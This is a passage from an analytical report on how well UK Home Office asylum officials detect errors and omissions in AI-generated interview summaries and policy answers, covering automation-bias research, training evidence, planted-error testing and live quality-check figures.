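The second official catches 81 faulty summaries instead of 225, even though she is as good as the first and the two never spoke. The third catches only about 40. By then almost all the remaining faults are omissions, so it would help much more to give one official a different task, such as listing the main facts from the transcript without seeing the summary.

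The officials are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share information. A manager who sees that a colleague has already approved the summary may read it less critically. If the manager reads only the decision letter, he can't catch an omission from the summary, because the letter will be consistent with it. Each official may also check less carefully because they are counting on the other.

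Even a mediocre automatic checker could catch some errors that a tired official misses, because it would have different weaknesses. But a checker that only tests whether the transcript supports each sentence would also miss omissions.

### What the experiments have found

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents that called for people to oversee government algorithms, including 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of guidance and ten documents about two controversial kinds of risk assessment tool. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make things worse in one respect, by giving governments a reason to adopt faulty tools and letting them blame the official when something goes wrong. The EDPS (2025), the EU's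 data protection supervisor, makes the milder point that adding a human "does not inherently ensure better outcomes".

Green's argument applies most directly to predictions, such as a score for the risk that a defendant will commit a crime if released. A judge can't check that score against the outcome, which hasn't happened yet. Checking a summary is more feasible for an asylum official, who can compare it with the transcript, provided she has the time and a reason to look.

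Human reviewers can miss a fault that isn't visible in any one case. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) examines how well human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. The European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre carried out the experiment, reports that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany took part. They were as likely to follow advice from an AI that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair.

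If reviewers accept good and bad advice equally often, their review doesn't lower the error rate. Suppose officials rejected 30% of ACS summaries regardless of quality. They would remove 270 of the 900 faulty summaries along with 2,730 good ones, and the remaining 7,000 would still have an error rate of 9%.

Even careful professionals could have missed the bias, because advice to hire a particular man can look reasonable whether or not the AI favours men. The bias only becomes visible over many decisions. Officials could miss a similar bias if ACS tended to summarise women's accounts less fully than men's, because an official with one woman's file would have nothing to compare it with. Someone would have to look for the pattern across hundreds of summaries.

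In this experiment, the fair AI reduced gender discrimination that human oversight had failed to prevent, although the participants' own biases still had some effect on their choices. Reviewers' prejudices can also affect which advice they accept, a problem that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call "selective adherence".

### When people and AI do better together

The case for human review is strongest for tasks that people do well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an official does in an asylum case.

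On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores, measured in standard deviations. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54).

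In one of the experiments, people worked with an AI that was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI. People classifying photos of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

In the bird task, the AI was wrong on 27 photos in every 100, and people using the AI were right on 17 more than the AI alone. They must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors, or 63%, and more if they also overruled some correct answers. In the hotel task, people overruled more of the AI's correct answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

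Checking a summary seems closer to the bird task, since an official with the right page in front of her can surely tell whether Yonas said that soldiers detained him. But people have to look at a photo to classify it, while the official can accept a summary without opening the transcript, in which case her skill at reading it doesn't help.

The latest evidence on generative AI is more discouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, the combination again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35). It beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was better than people at the task, but not when people were better. This casts some doubt on whether the bird result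 would apply to a tool like ACS.

The new analysis is itself an example of people reviewing AI output. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Finding no errors in 30 papers would only rule out error rates above 9.5%, with 95% confidence. The researchers describe their audit as a sanity check.

Both analyses also average over very different tasks and measures, so neither predicts results well for any one tool. An official could work faster and reach better decisions on average with ACS while still missing most of its omissions. The detection rates of 50% and 80% are assumptions, and measuring the real rates would require an experiment in which officials review summaries with known faults.

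### The complaint about IPIC

An official who suspects an error may still let it pass if rejecting the output is a nuisance. This concern is part of a dispute about IPIC, the Home Office tool that recommends which immigration enforcement cases staff should act on. In August 2025 the campaign group Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which makes recommendations on GPS tagging. The group's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept the tools' recommendations with little scrutiny, and that staff receive unclear and inconsistent guidance.

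The ICO has not upheld these allegations, but a screen could easily have the effect that the group describes. On a hypothetical screen, not necessarily like IPIC's, accepting a recommendation might take one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation that takes three minutes. If a caseworker gets 60 recommendations in a day and thinks ten are wrong, rejecting them all takes her half an hour. On a busy day she might reject the three worst and accept the rest. Seven recommendations that she thinks are wrong would then go through, even though the software allows her to reject any of them.

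Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove the difference in effort, but staff might soon paste the same sentence into every acceptance. It would be better to ask something the official can't answer without opening the file, such as which document supports the recommendation.

The Home Office had described the tool quite differently in an earlier freedom of information case. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), it said that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either, and that it encourages them to reject unsuitable ones. Accepting a recommendation doesn't start the enforcement action, because staff still have to enter the action in another system. The department also said that IPIC only suggests which case to deal with next. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, which draws on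 the complaint, describes recommendations related to decisions on whether to detain and remove people.

The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in that case, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold documents and did not assess how carefully staff review recommendations. The case also came nine months before the complaint. The Home Office could encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still give them a screen that makes rejection tedious.

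Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating the complaint, but did not quote the regulator. The ICO's March 2026 *AI and biometrics strategy update* describes continuing talks with government departments about automated decisions and says the ICO will give its conclusions later in the year, but does not mention IPIC. After the Helios reprimand, a spokesperson said the ICO was "actively engaging with the Home Office" on immigration matters, according to Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors*. Privacy International's page on the complaint reports no outcome.

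The ICO has rejected similar claims about human involvement elsewhere. Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reports that many employers told the regulator their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's evidence suggested that the decisions often lacked meaningful human involvement, which is also a legal test.

An acceptance rate alone wouldn't settle the argument about IPIC. If staff accept 98% of recommendations, the tool may be excellent or the staff may be inattentive. The Home Office checks a random sample of IPIC's data or rules every year, but this tests the tool, not the staff who review its recommendations. To test the reviewers, the department would have to measure how often they reject recommendations it already knows are wrong.

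### Designs that make faults easier to catch

Review is worthwhile even at modest detection rates. Officials who detect 50% of faulty summaries still stop 450 in every 10,000 summaries, and a department can raise that number by changing how the tool presents its output.

Linked sources are the most obvious improvement. If they cut each check from three minutes to 20 seconds, checking 20 sentences takes about seven minutes instead of an hour. That is less than the 23 minutes that ACS saved, though the official still has to click on the links.

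Ordinary links don't reveal omissions, but the software could help the official find them by showing the transcript with cited passages in grey and uncited ones in black. The official could then skim the black passages, including the one about the beating in May, for anything important. This would only work if the links were accurate. If the sentence about March also wrongly cited the passage about May, the software would grey out the beating.

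An official who records her view before seeing the AI's output is less likely to anchor on it. She reads the transcript, lists the facts that matter and only then opens the summary. If her list includes a beating that the summary leaves out, she has found an omission. A 2021 paper cited in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) reports that cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think before they rely on an AI, can reduce overreliance.

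For a tool like IPIC, this would take little time, because the caseworker could note her own choice in a few words before the recommendation appears. For ACS, it would use up most of the time saved, so the Home Office could instead require it in a random tenth of cases. That would show how often the summaries leave out facts that officials consider important, though it wouldn't directly protect the other nine-tenths.

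A more radical change is to give the person and the tool different jobs. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the tool. AI explanations were also associated with a larger improvement over people alone, although the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. The researchers treat the newer findings as exploratory because experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

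In asylum work, the tool could produce an index instead of a summary, with entries such as "visits by soldiers, pages 12, 13 and 31". The official would then have to read what happened in Yonas's own account. The index could still omit page 31, and she would save less time, but she would be much less likely to pick up an invented detention or a wrong description of his politics from the tool.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

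Any of these designs might fail in practice. A department can test a design by inserting known errors into some summaries, giving those summaries to officials as part of their ordinary work, and counting how many of the errors they report. If officials report 70 of 100 planted errors, their estimated detection rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

This also gives an estimate of how many real faults officials missed. Suppose they report 630 real faulty summaries during the same period. If they detect real faults as often as planted ones, 70% of the time, there were about 630 / 0.7 = 900 faulty summaries, and officials missed about 270 of them.

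The estimate depends heavily on planting realistic faults. Suppose 50 of the 100 planted faults were fabrications, of which officials found 46, and 50 were omissions, of which they found 24. If four-fifths of the real faults are omissions, the true detection rate is closer to 57%. The 630 reports would then correspond to about 1,100 faulty summaries, nearly 480 of them undetected. The department should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of fault and estimate how common each kind is.

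Planted errors may also help officials stay alert when real faults are rare. An official who meets a planted error every few weeks has a reason to keep looking, and she can learn straight away what she missed. Her vigilance may fall once the planting stops, so a department that tests officials for a month and then quotes the result for years will probably overstate how vigilant they are.

No planted error should reach a decision. The safest method is to use invented claimants, but officials may recognise these cases and read them more carefully. If the department uses real files, the software has to reveal each planted error and restore the correct summary as soon as the official finishes her review. Anchoring remains a problem even then, because an official who has just read that soldiers detained Yonas may not entirely forget it.

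Green proposes requiring agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Agencies could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. A trial with planted errors could supply much of the evidence for ACS. If officials found 46 of 50 fabrications but only 24 of 50 omissions, the Home Office could reasonably rely on them to catch an invented detention. It would need another safeguard to catch an omission like that of the beating in May.

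## What staff training can and cannot correct

Staff training might help officials find more than 24 of 50 omissions. It might also teach them to ask APS better questions, or just make them suspicious of everything. Ministers have cited staff training when Parliament asked about the tools' accuracy and oversight, but have not said which of these effects they expect.

### What officials can learn

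| What the official learns | Example | Step of review it affects |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's limits | A summary can leave out an event and still read like a complete story | Suspecting a fault |
| How to write prompts | Name the country, and ask about relatives as well as deserters | None, because it changes the answer before review begins |
| A habit of checking sources | Open the transcript before copying anything into her notes | Finding the source and comparing |
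| How to spot a particular error | "Active member" may be an inflated version of something weaker | Suspecting a fault and comparing |

An official can have any one of these without the others. She may know that LLMs fabricate and still not open Yonas's transcript when she is busy. Or she may open it out of habit, read about the two meetings and decide that "active member" is close enough. A course can teach her where to report a fault, but it can't give her the authority to correct a record or the time to reconsider a claim.

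### Why the tool stays as faulty as before

Staff training doesn't change the model, its standing instructions or the documents it searches. Officials type nothing into ACS, so teaching them about it can't make its summaries more accurate. If 900 of 10,000 summaries were faulty before a course, about 900 will be faulty afterwards. (A course on interviewing might produce clearer transcripts, which could help a little.)

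The course works mainly by raising the detection rate. If officials detect 70% of faulty summaries instead of 50%, the number they miss falls from 450 to 270. This is a large improvement, but it depends on every official repeating the effort on every file, and new recruits start without the training.

APS is partly an exception because officials write the prompts. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 answers are faulty, 20 of them because of a badly written question, and officials detect half of the faulty answers, so 50 pass. If a course on prompts prevents half of those 20 errors, 45 pass. If a course on checking instead raises the detection rate to 60%, 40 pass. With both courses, 36 pass. Laban and colleagues found that models do much better when they get all the facts in one message, and a course on prompts could teach officials to write their questions that way.

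### When the official lacks time or the source

Training can convince an official that she should check a summary, but she may still lack the time to check all of it. If each check takes three minutes, she can check only seven of a summary's 20 sentences in the 23 minutes that ACS saved. If one sentence is a fabrication and she picks the seven at random, she has a 35% chance of checking it. Training could help her choose better, though a plausible fabrication contains few clues.

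According to Context, some pilot users complained that references to the transcript were missing. Fewer than half of the caseworkers who tested ACS said it gave them the correct information.

Officials may also have little time to spare. According to the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), Tuckett's inspectors found a strong focus on productivity. The backlog of initial decisions fell during the inspection, while the quality of decisions declined to what he called an "unacceptable level".

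Competing tasks are a known cause of poor checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that people become complacent about automation when other work competes for their attention. This happens to experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. The review also concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions".

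A course that can't prevent a bias may still reduce it. An experimental study Manzey co-wrote two years earlier shows how much the type of course can matter.

### A warning compared with practice

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft's air supply. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the readings themselves, but each reading took a click to display and disappeared after ten seconds, and they had two other small tasks to do.

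The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid then worked perfectly through ten practice faults for half of them. For the others, it gave no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

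| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

A general awareness course provides roughly what a warning does. In this experiment, a warning left most people unprepared for the first failure, while those who had practised with missed alarms did far better. The experiment can't separate the effect of experiencing failures from the effect of feedback, but a department would presumably want to offer both.

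The sample was tiny. The researchers excluded one student, and the percentages for the first missed fault suggest that 8 of 10 people overlooked it after only a warning, compared with 2 of 11 after practice. The 95% range for the true rate is therefore roughly 44% to 97% with only a warning and 2% to 52% with practice. This is fairly convincing evidence that practice helped, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

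Practice with missed alarms did nothing to stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, from 2006, in which people who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't watch the readings more closely when there was no alarm.

This matters for ACS if the comparison holds. A missed alarm resembles an omission because nothing on the screen looks wrong, while a wrong diagnosis is more like a fabrication. Fabrications make striking training examples, but a course built around them might leave officials just as likely to overlook an omission like the beating in May.

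Another result suggests that courses need to teach more than the habit of checking. A fifth of the people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had first looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

### Whether the effect lasts

The spacecraft test took place on the same day as the practice and lasted 100 minutes, so it didn't measure what people would remember months later. It does show that people can learn a lot from one real failure. Most of the students who had only been warned overlooked the first fault the system missed, but they did almost as well as the others on the second, probably because the air readings had gone badly wrong in the meantime.

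Asylum officials rarely get that lesson. If an official overlooks the beating missing from the summary, nothing alerts her to the mistake, and she refuses the claim and moves on to the next file. She could therefore learn less about ACS's omissions from years of using it than from an afternoon of practice on summaries with known faults.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an automated aid before it failed, and found that failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. Staff might therefore remember a fault they found during practice even after a long run of good summaries, but a few hours at a simulator are a poor guide to months of casework.

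### Physicians with 20 hours of AI literacy

No published trial seems to have tested whether staff training helps public officials catch errors in LLM output. The closest recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the course covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output.

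NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, reports that 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. One group saw error-free suggestions, while the other saw some suggestions to which the researchers had added clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted the model, and the group that received faulty advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

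Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, gives the average scores as 84.9% with good advice and 73.3% with faulty advice. He calls this a 14-percentage-point drop, but the averages differ by only 11.6 points, so his figure may include a statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, faulty advice lowered the average score on the cases with errors by about 23 points.

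The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It therefore can't establish Patel's conclusion that "This isn't an education problem." Physicians who had taken the course lost 11.6 points. If they would have lost 25 without it, the course more than halved the damage, but it may also have made no difference. The trial does show that physicians were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of instruction, which is a good reason to doubt that a shorter general course would fully protect asylum officials.

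The comparison isn't exact, because an official can look up what Yonas said, while a physician judging a suggested diagnosis has to rely largely on her own knowledge. With enough time and a linked transcript, officials might do considerably better than the physicians. An official without these has to judge whether a sentence sounds right, which is more like the physician's task.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

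A course can raise the detection rate just by making officials suspicious. To find out whether their judgement has improved, a department also needs the false alarm rate, which is the share of good summaries that they wrongly suspect. A standard measure combines the two:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes about −1.64. A higher d′ means a person is better at telling faulty summaries from good ones. The table compares two invented courses, using 10,000 summaries, 900 of which are faulty.

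| | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Faulty summaries detected | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 50% | 5% | 450 | 455 | 1.64 |
| After an awareness course | 70% | 15% | 630 | 1,365 | 1.56 |
| After practice with feedback | 70% | 5% | 630 | 455 | 2.17 |

Both courses lead officials to detect the same number of faults. But after the awareness course they are no better at telling good summaries from bad ones, and they raise three times as many false alarms.

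More suspicion can still be worthwhile. The awareness course produces 910 extra false alarms and 180 extra detections, or about five false alarms for each additional faulty summary found. At three minutes per false alarm, reviewers spend roughly 15 minutes for each extra detection, which seems a small amount of time for an asylum decision.

Rejecting a suspicious answer without checking it is more dangerous. When APS correctly answers that the government imprisons deserters, an official who has learned to distrust the tool might discount a real risk to Yonas. A course should therefore include many correct answers, so that officials also practise accepting them.

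The experiments give little information about this side effect. In the spacecraft study, people who had practised with missed alarms looked up about 19 readings a minute when the aid showed no fault, compared with about 14 for those who had only been warned. They checked a working system about a third more often, but the study didn't measure whether they also rejected correct diagnoses. The physicians' trial can't show this either, because all its participants took the course.

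### What the Home Office has said

On 13 April 2026 Norris answered a member of Parliament's question about guidance for caseworkers on ACS and APS. He wrote that there was no standard operating procedure for APS. He added that everyone in the department had to complete an "AI for all" learning package in 2025, and that caseworkers received "comprehensive training on the use of APS before it was operationalised".

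Four days later, Norris repeated both points when asked about oversight and independent audits. Staff training is an odd answer to that question, because it doesn't show whether officials are catching errors. On 28 April Norris said again that all caseworkers had received comprehensive training on APS. In his other answer that day, he described plans for evaluation and feedback on ACS but didn't mention training staff to use it.

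The public statements mention a specific course for APS and a general package for all staff, but no course for ACS. Alsherif and Deen call the staff training inadequate and object that the minister gave no detail of the general package's content, length or assessment. A package for the whole department must suit people who never see an asylum claim, so it probably spends little time on finding omissions in interview summaries.

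The APS course may well have been good, but it took place before the tool's launch, so it can't have reached officials who joined later unless the department has repeated it. The obvious place to repeat it would be the initial programme for new decision-makers. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Sheffield asks about training for asylum application caseworkers* (2026) reproduces a July answer from the Home Office minister Lord Hanson, who says the programme lasts nine weeks and covers legislation, policy and the Refugee Convention. He also lists courses on medical evidence, fraudulent documents, intelligence referrals and trauma, but none on APS or ACS. The bishop hadn't asked about AI, so the omission is only weak evidence that the programme doesn't cover it.

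Open Rights Group claims that ministers' correspondence and the department's replies to freedom of information requests give "conflicting accounts of the training given to caseworkers". The April answers to Parliament are consistent with one another about training, so any contradiction must involve the correspondence or the freedom of information replies. The group also reports that the Home Office refused to provide key information about staff training. Without that information, outsiders cannot assess whether the training is "comprehensive".

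The scope of Tuckett's inspection of asylum casework included the effectiveness of staff training. But the inspection ended in December 2025, four months before the national rollout of ACS, so it couldn't have tested how well officials across the country had learned to check the tool's summaries.

### Measuring the effect of a course

Completion records show that officials took a course, and surveys show how they feel about the tool, but neither measures how well they catch errors. Norris reported that 23% of users in the ACS pilot were not fully confident in the summaries that specialists had let through. A course might lower that figure by reassuring users or raise it by alarming them, and the department still wouldn't know whether they caught more errors.

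Before claiming that staff training mitigates inaccuracy, a department would need to compare how many planted errors officials detect before and after the course. It also needs a comparison group, because people get better at a test by taking it and better at using a tool by using it. The fairest method is to choose at random which officials take the course first, and test the others while they wait. Suppose the results for omissions are as follows:

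| Omissions detected | Before the course | One week after | Four months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials who took the course | 48% | 72% | 60% |
| Officials still waiting | 48% | 56% | 56% |

The course added 16 percentage points after a week, but only four after four months. The one-week figure is the 24-point improvement among staff who took the course minus the eight-point improvement in the waiting group, which had not taken it.

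The test needs to be large enough to detect such differences. If each group reviewed 50 omissions, the 16-point effect would have a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 200 omissions per group, the margin would fall to about nine points. For a four-point effect, the department would need nearly 1,200 omissions per group to bring the margin down to four points. Testing many officials on a few summaries each would also be better than testing a few officials on many, because one unusually careful person can distort the result.

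A test of the training should plant errors in officials' ordinary work, with the usual time limits and access to sources. It should also include good summaries, to measure false alarms, and kinds of error the course didn't cover, to find out whether officials have learned to check summaries or only to recognise the course's examples.

The department could then estimate the course's practical effect. If 360 of every 10,000 summaries contain an omission, a four-point improvement in detection means staff catch about 14 more of them. At the 60% detection rate in the table, they would still miss 144.

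## Checks in live use: the Home Office's asylum tools

The Home Office has not published how many faulty summaries its officials catch. The public evidence is a short evaluation of the 2024 pilots, ministers' answers to Parliament, and some replies to freedom of information requests about ACS since its national rollout. The failure rate in the later checks is more than twice that in the pilot, although the two figures measure slightly different things.

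### What the 2024 pilots measured

The Home Office developed the tools with the company Methods Analytics, according to Open Rights Group. The department tried each tool in two decision-making units, the regional offices that interview claimants and decide their claims. It compared officials who had the tool with officials who worked as usual.

| | ACS | APS |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
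| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The ACS saving was 32%, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. Officials using APS saved most of their 37 minutes while writing the decision. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), which summarises an article in the magazine WIRED, quotes government estimates that put the combined saving at around an hour per case. This appears to be the sum of the two results, but the pilots took place in different units, and the Home Office reports no measurements of officials using both tools on the same case.

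The savings are uncertain. Officials logged their own cases, and the Home Office acknowledges that all its methods relied on self-reporting. The ACS test groups logged only about three cases per official in each eight-week phase, so they either used few summaries or left many cases out. The comparison group was also small. If one of its 15 members took an hour longer per transcript than the others, the group's average would rise by about four minutes. The Home Office gives no margin of error and doesn't explain how it assigned officials to the groups, so part of the 23 minutes could reflect differences between the officials.

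### Users' confidence

The finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the ACS summaries comes from a survey with 26 responses, so it probably reflects the answers of six people. Even if the respondents were typical of all users, the true share could be anywhere from about 9% to 44%. These responses came after the first phase. Only six people responded after the second, and the Home Office excluded their answers.

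Most respondents (77%) felt the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% felt it gave them the right amount of information. Context reported the second figure as fewer than half getting "the correct information", which makes a complaint about quantity sound like one about accuracy.

For APS, 79% of the 39 respondents were confident that the answers accurately represented the country notes, and two (5%) were not. Just over half said they would keep using the tool. Users judged that it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. However, an official who has read only the tool's answer about deserters can't tell whether it leaves out the risk to the deserters' relatives.

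### The finding on decision quality

The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to affect the quality of decisions. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks, and found that similar proportions were sound with and without the tools. In the ACS pilot, none of their reasons for marking down decisions related to the summaries.

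The evaluation doesn't give the size of the sample. If about 60% of decisions are sound and assessors reviewed all 429 logged ACS cases, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points. With 40 cases from each group, it would be about 21 points. The pilot could have ruled out a very large drop in the share of sound decisions, but it could easily have missed a tool that made one decision in 50 unsound.

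Assessors may also have had no way to identify the cause of a fault. If a decision letter left out the beating in May, an assessor who read the transcript would notice. To trace the omission to ACS, the assessor would also have to open the summary and find the beating missing there.

### What the screening hides

In the pilot, technical specialists (experienced staff who normally check officials' decisions) reviewed every ACS summary before use. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested ACS together with a specialist check. The national rollout doesn't appear to include that check, since the only specialist reviews disclosed since April cover a small sample.

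Suppose ACS produces 1,000 summaries, of which 112 are faulty, and the specialists find 90 of those.

| | With specialist screening | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that reach officials | 910 | 1,000 |
| Faulty summaries among them | 22 | 112 |
| Share that are faulty | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Faulty summaries that pass if officials detect half | 11 | 56 |

The officials are equally good at catching errors in both columns, but they let through five times as many without the screening. The actual ratio could be smaller, because officials who see errors more often may become more alert.

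This affects nearly all the pilot's results. In the example, only about one screened case in 80 contains an error that the official misses, and even a thorough quality check could easily miss an effect that small. The pilot may also overstate the time saved in live use, because an official who knows that a specialist has checked a summary has less reason to check it herself. The figure on confidence also covers only the summaries that had passed the specialist's check.

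Screening everything in live use would take a lot of time. A specialist who read at the comparison group's pace would spend 72 minutes on each transcript, while the tool saves 23 minutes. A quicker check would probably miss more omissions, since finding them requires reading the transcript.

### The 203 live checks

Between April and July 2026, specialists checked 203 ACS summaries from live use. Illingworth links this figure to a freedom of information request about quality assurance after deployment, published on the website WhatDoTheyKnow. Of the 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 in neither group.

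Neither Illingworth nor the Electronic Immigration Network, which describes Open Rights Group's full report, explains those 19. Summaries that fail or that a specialist flags go to a second review, and 56 had been through one. If the 19 were flagged summaries, 64 needed a second review, and eight of those reviews were probably still outstanding. This explanation fits the figures but is a guess until the Home Office confirms it.

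Of the 56 summaries in the second review, 30 failed again. How bad the results look therefore depends on how one counts:

| Way of counting | Summaries | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the second review | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11% to 20% |
| Failed the first review | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17% to 28% |
| Failed the first review, ignoring the unexplained 19 | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19% to 31% |
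| Failed the first review or unexplained | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26% to 38% |

The intervals are valid only if the summaries were chosen at random, and the Home Office hasn't explained how they were chosen. If the specialists looked mainly at long or complicated interviews, the rates are probably too high for ACS as a whole. If they took whatever a few cooperative units sent them, the rates could be too high or too low.

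The second review also shows how much specialists disagree. If all 45 failures went through it, at least 15 of them passed the second time, because only 30 summaries failed in the end. So at least a third of the original failures were either mistakes or close calls. Some of the 139 passes could be mistakes as well, but passes don't seem to get a second review, so the process would probably miss them. Rechecking a random 30 of the passes would help.

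### How much of the live output the checks cover

Open Rights Group calculates that the specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated in those four months. The calculation assumes about 70,000 summaries, based on the average number of cases the department handles each month. The Home Office hasn't disclosed the real number, but 70,000 interviews seems too high for April to July, because the department had met its goal of getting the whole queue for initial decisions below 50,000 by November 2025.

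The percentage of summaries checked has little effect on the precision of the estimated failure rate. A random sample of 203 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The percentage matters much more for protecting claimants. If the department generated 7,000 summaries and 22% were bad enough to fail, about 1,550 would have failed a check, and specialists found 45 of them. The officials who received the other 1,500 or so were the only safeguard against their errors.

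Open Rights Group also states that there is "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries. This seems inconsistent with its own figure for specialist checks, unless it means that no check is mandatory before an official uses a summary. Its criticism of APS is clearer, as it found no quality control for the text that APS generates.

### Comparing the pilot with live use

Open Rights Group describes the failure rates of 22% and 15% in the first and second live reviews as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. For the first review, the difference is also statistically significant. If the 334 logged cases were those whose summaries passed the screening, specialists reviewed about 367 summaries in the pilot, and the 95% interval for the 9% is roughly 6% to 12%. The first live review's interval is 17% to 28%, well above the pilot's. The second review's interval of 11% to 20% overlaps with the pilot's,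 so that increase is much less certain.

The two sets of checks also used different criteria. Specialists in the pilot removed summaries with inaccurate or missing information. In live use, according to the Home Office's September response, a summary fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview.

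The live rule is more lenient about omissions, so applying the pilot's rule to the same 203 summaries might have produced more failures. But the live rule is also stricter in that it can fail an accurate summary for being useless. The interviews may also have been harder in live use than in the two pilot units, and the model or its instructions may have changed. The increase therefore does not prove that ACS has got worse, but it is a good reason not to quote the 9% as the tool's current error rate.

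### How omissions pass the marking form

Specialists mark each live summary on five criteria. One of them, relevance, covers omitted facts, but Illingworth reports that even the lowest relevance score can't make a summary fail.

A specialist might plausibly mark four summaries of Yonas's interview like this:

| Summary | Consistency | Relevance | Useful for orientation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
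| Claims that soldiers detained him | Low | High | Yes | Fail |
| Leaves out the beating in May | High | Low | Yes | Pass |
| Calls him an active party member | Middling | High | Yes | Pass |
| Mentions only that he fears soldiers | High | Low | No | Fail |

The second summary would mislead an official who relied on it, yet it passes because every sentence is true and it helps her orient herself. A stricter specialist could fail it as not useful because it omits the beating. The form allows both judgements, which may partly explain why so many summaries failed one review and passed the next.

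The rule makes some sense if ACS is only an orientation aid. An official who is about to read the whole transcript needs only a rough idea of the case, and she will soon find any event the summary left out, provided she reads carefully. But the check is supposed to protect claimants when officials don't read everything, so the rule can't be justified by assuming that they do.

The Home Office presumably already holds the relevance scores for all 203 summaries. Publishing the number with low scores would take almost no work and would give outsiders their first separate measure of omission in ACS.

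### Seven reports in four months

Officials who notice a bad summary can report it to a dedicated inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months. Taken alone, this number tells us almost nothing about the summaries, because it depends on three things:

number of reports = faulty summaries × share that officials notice × share of those that they report

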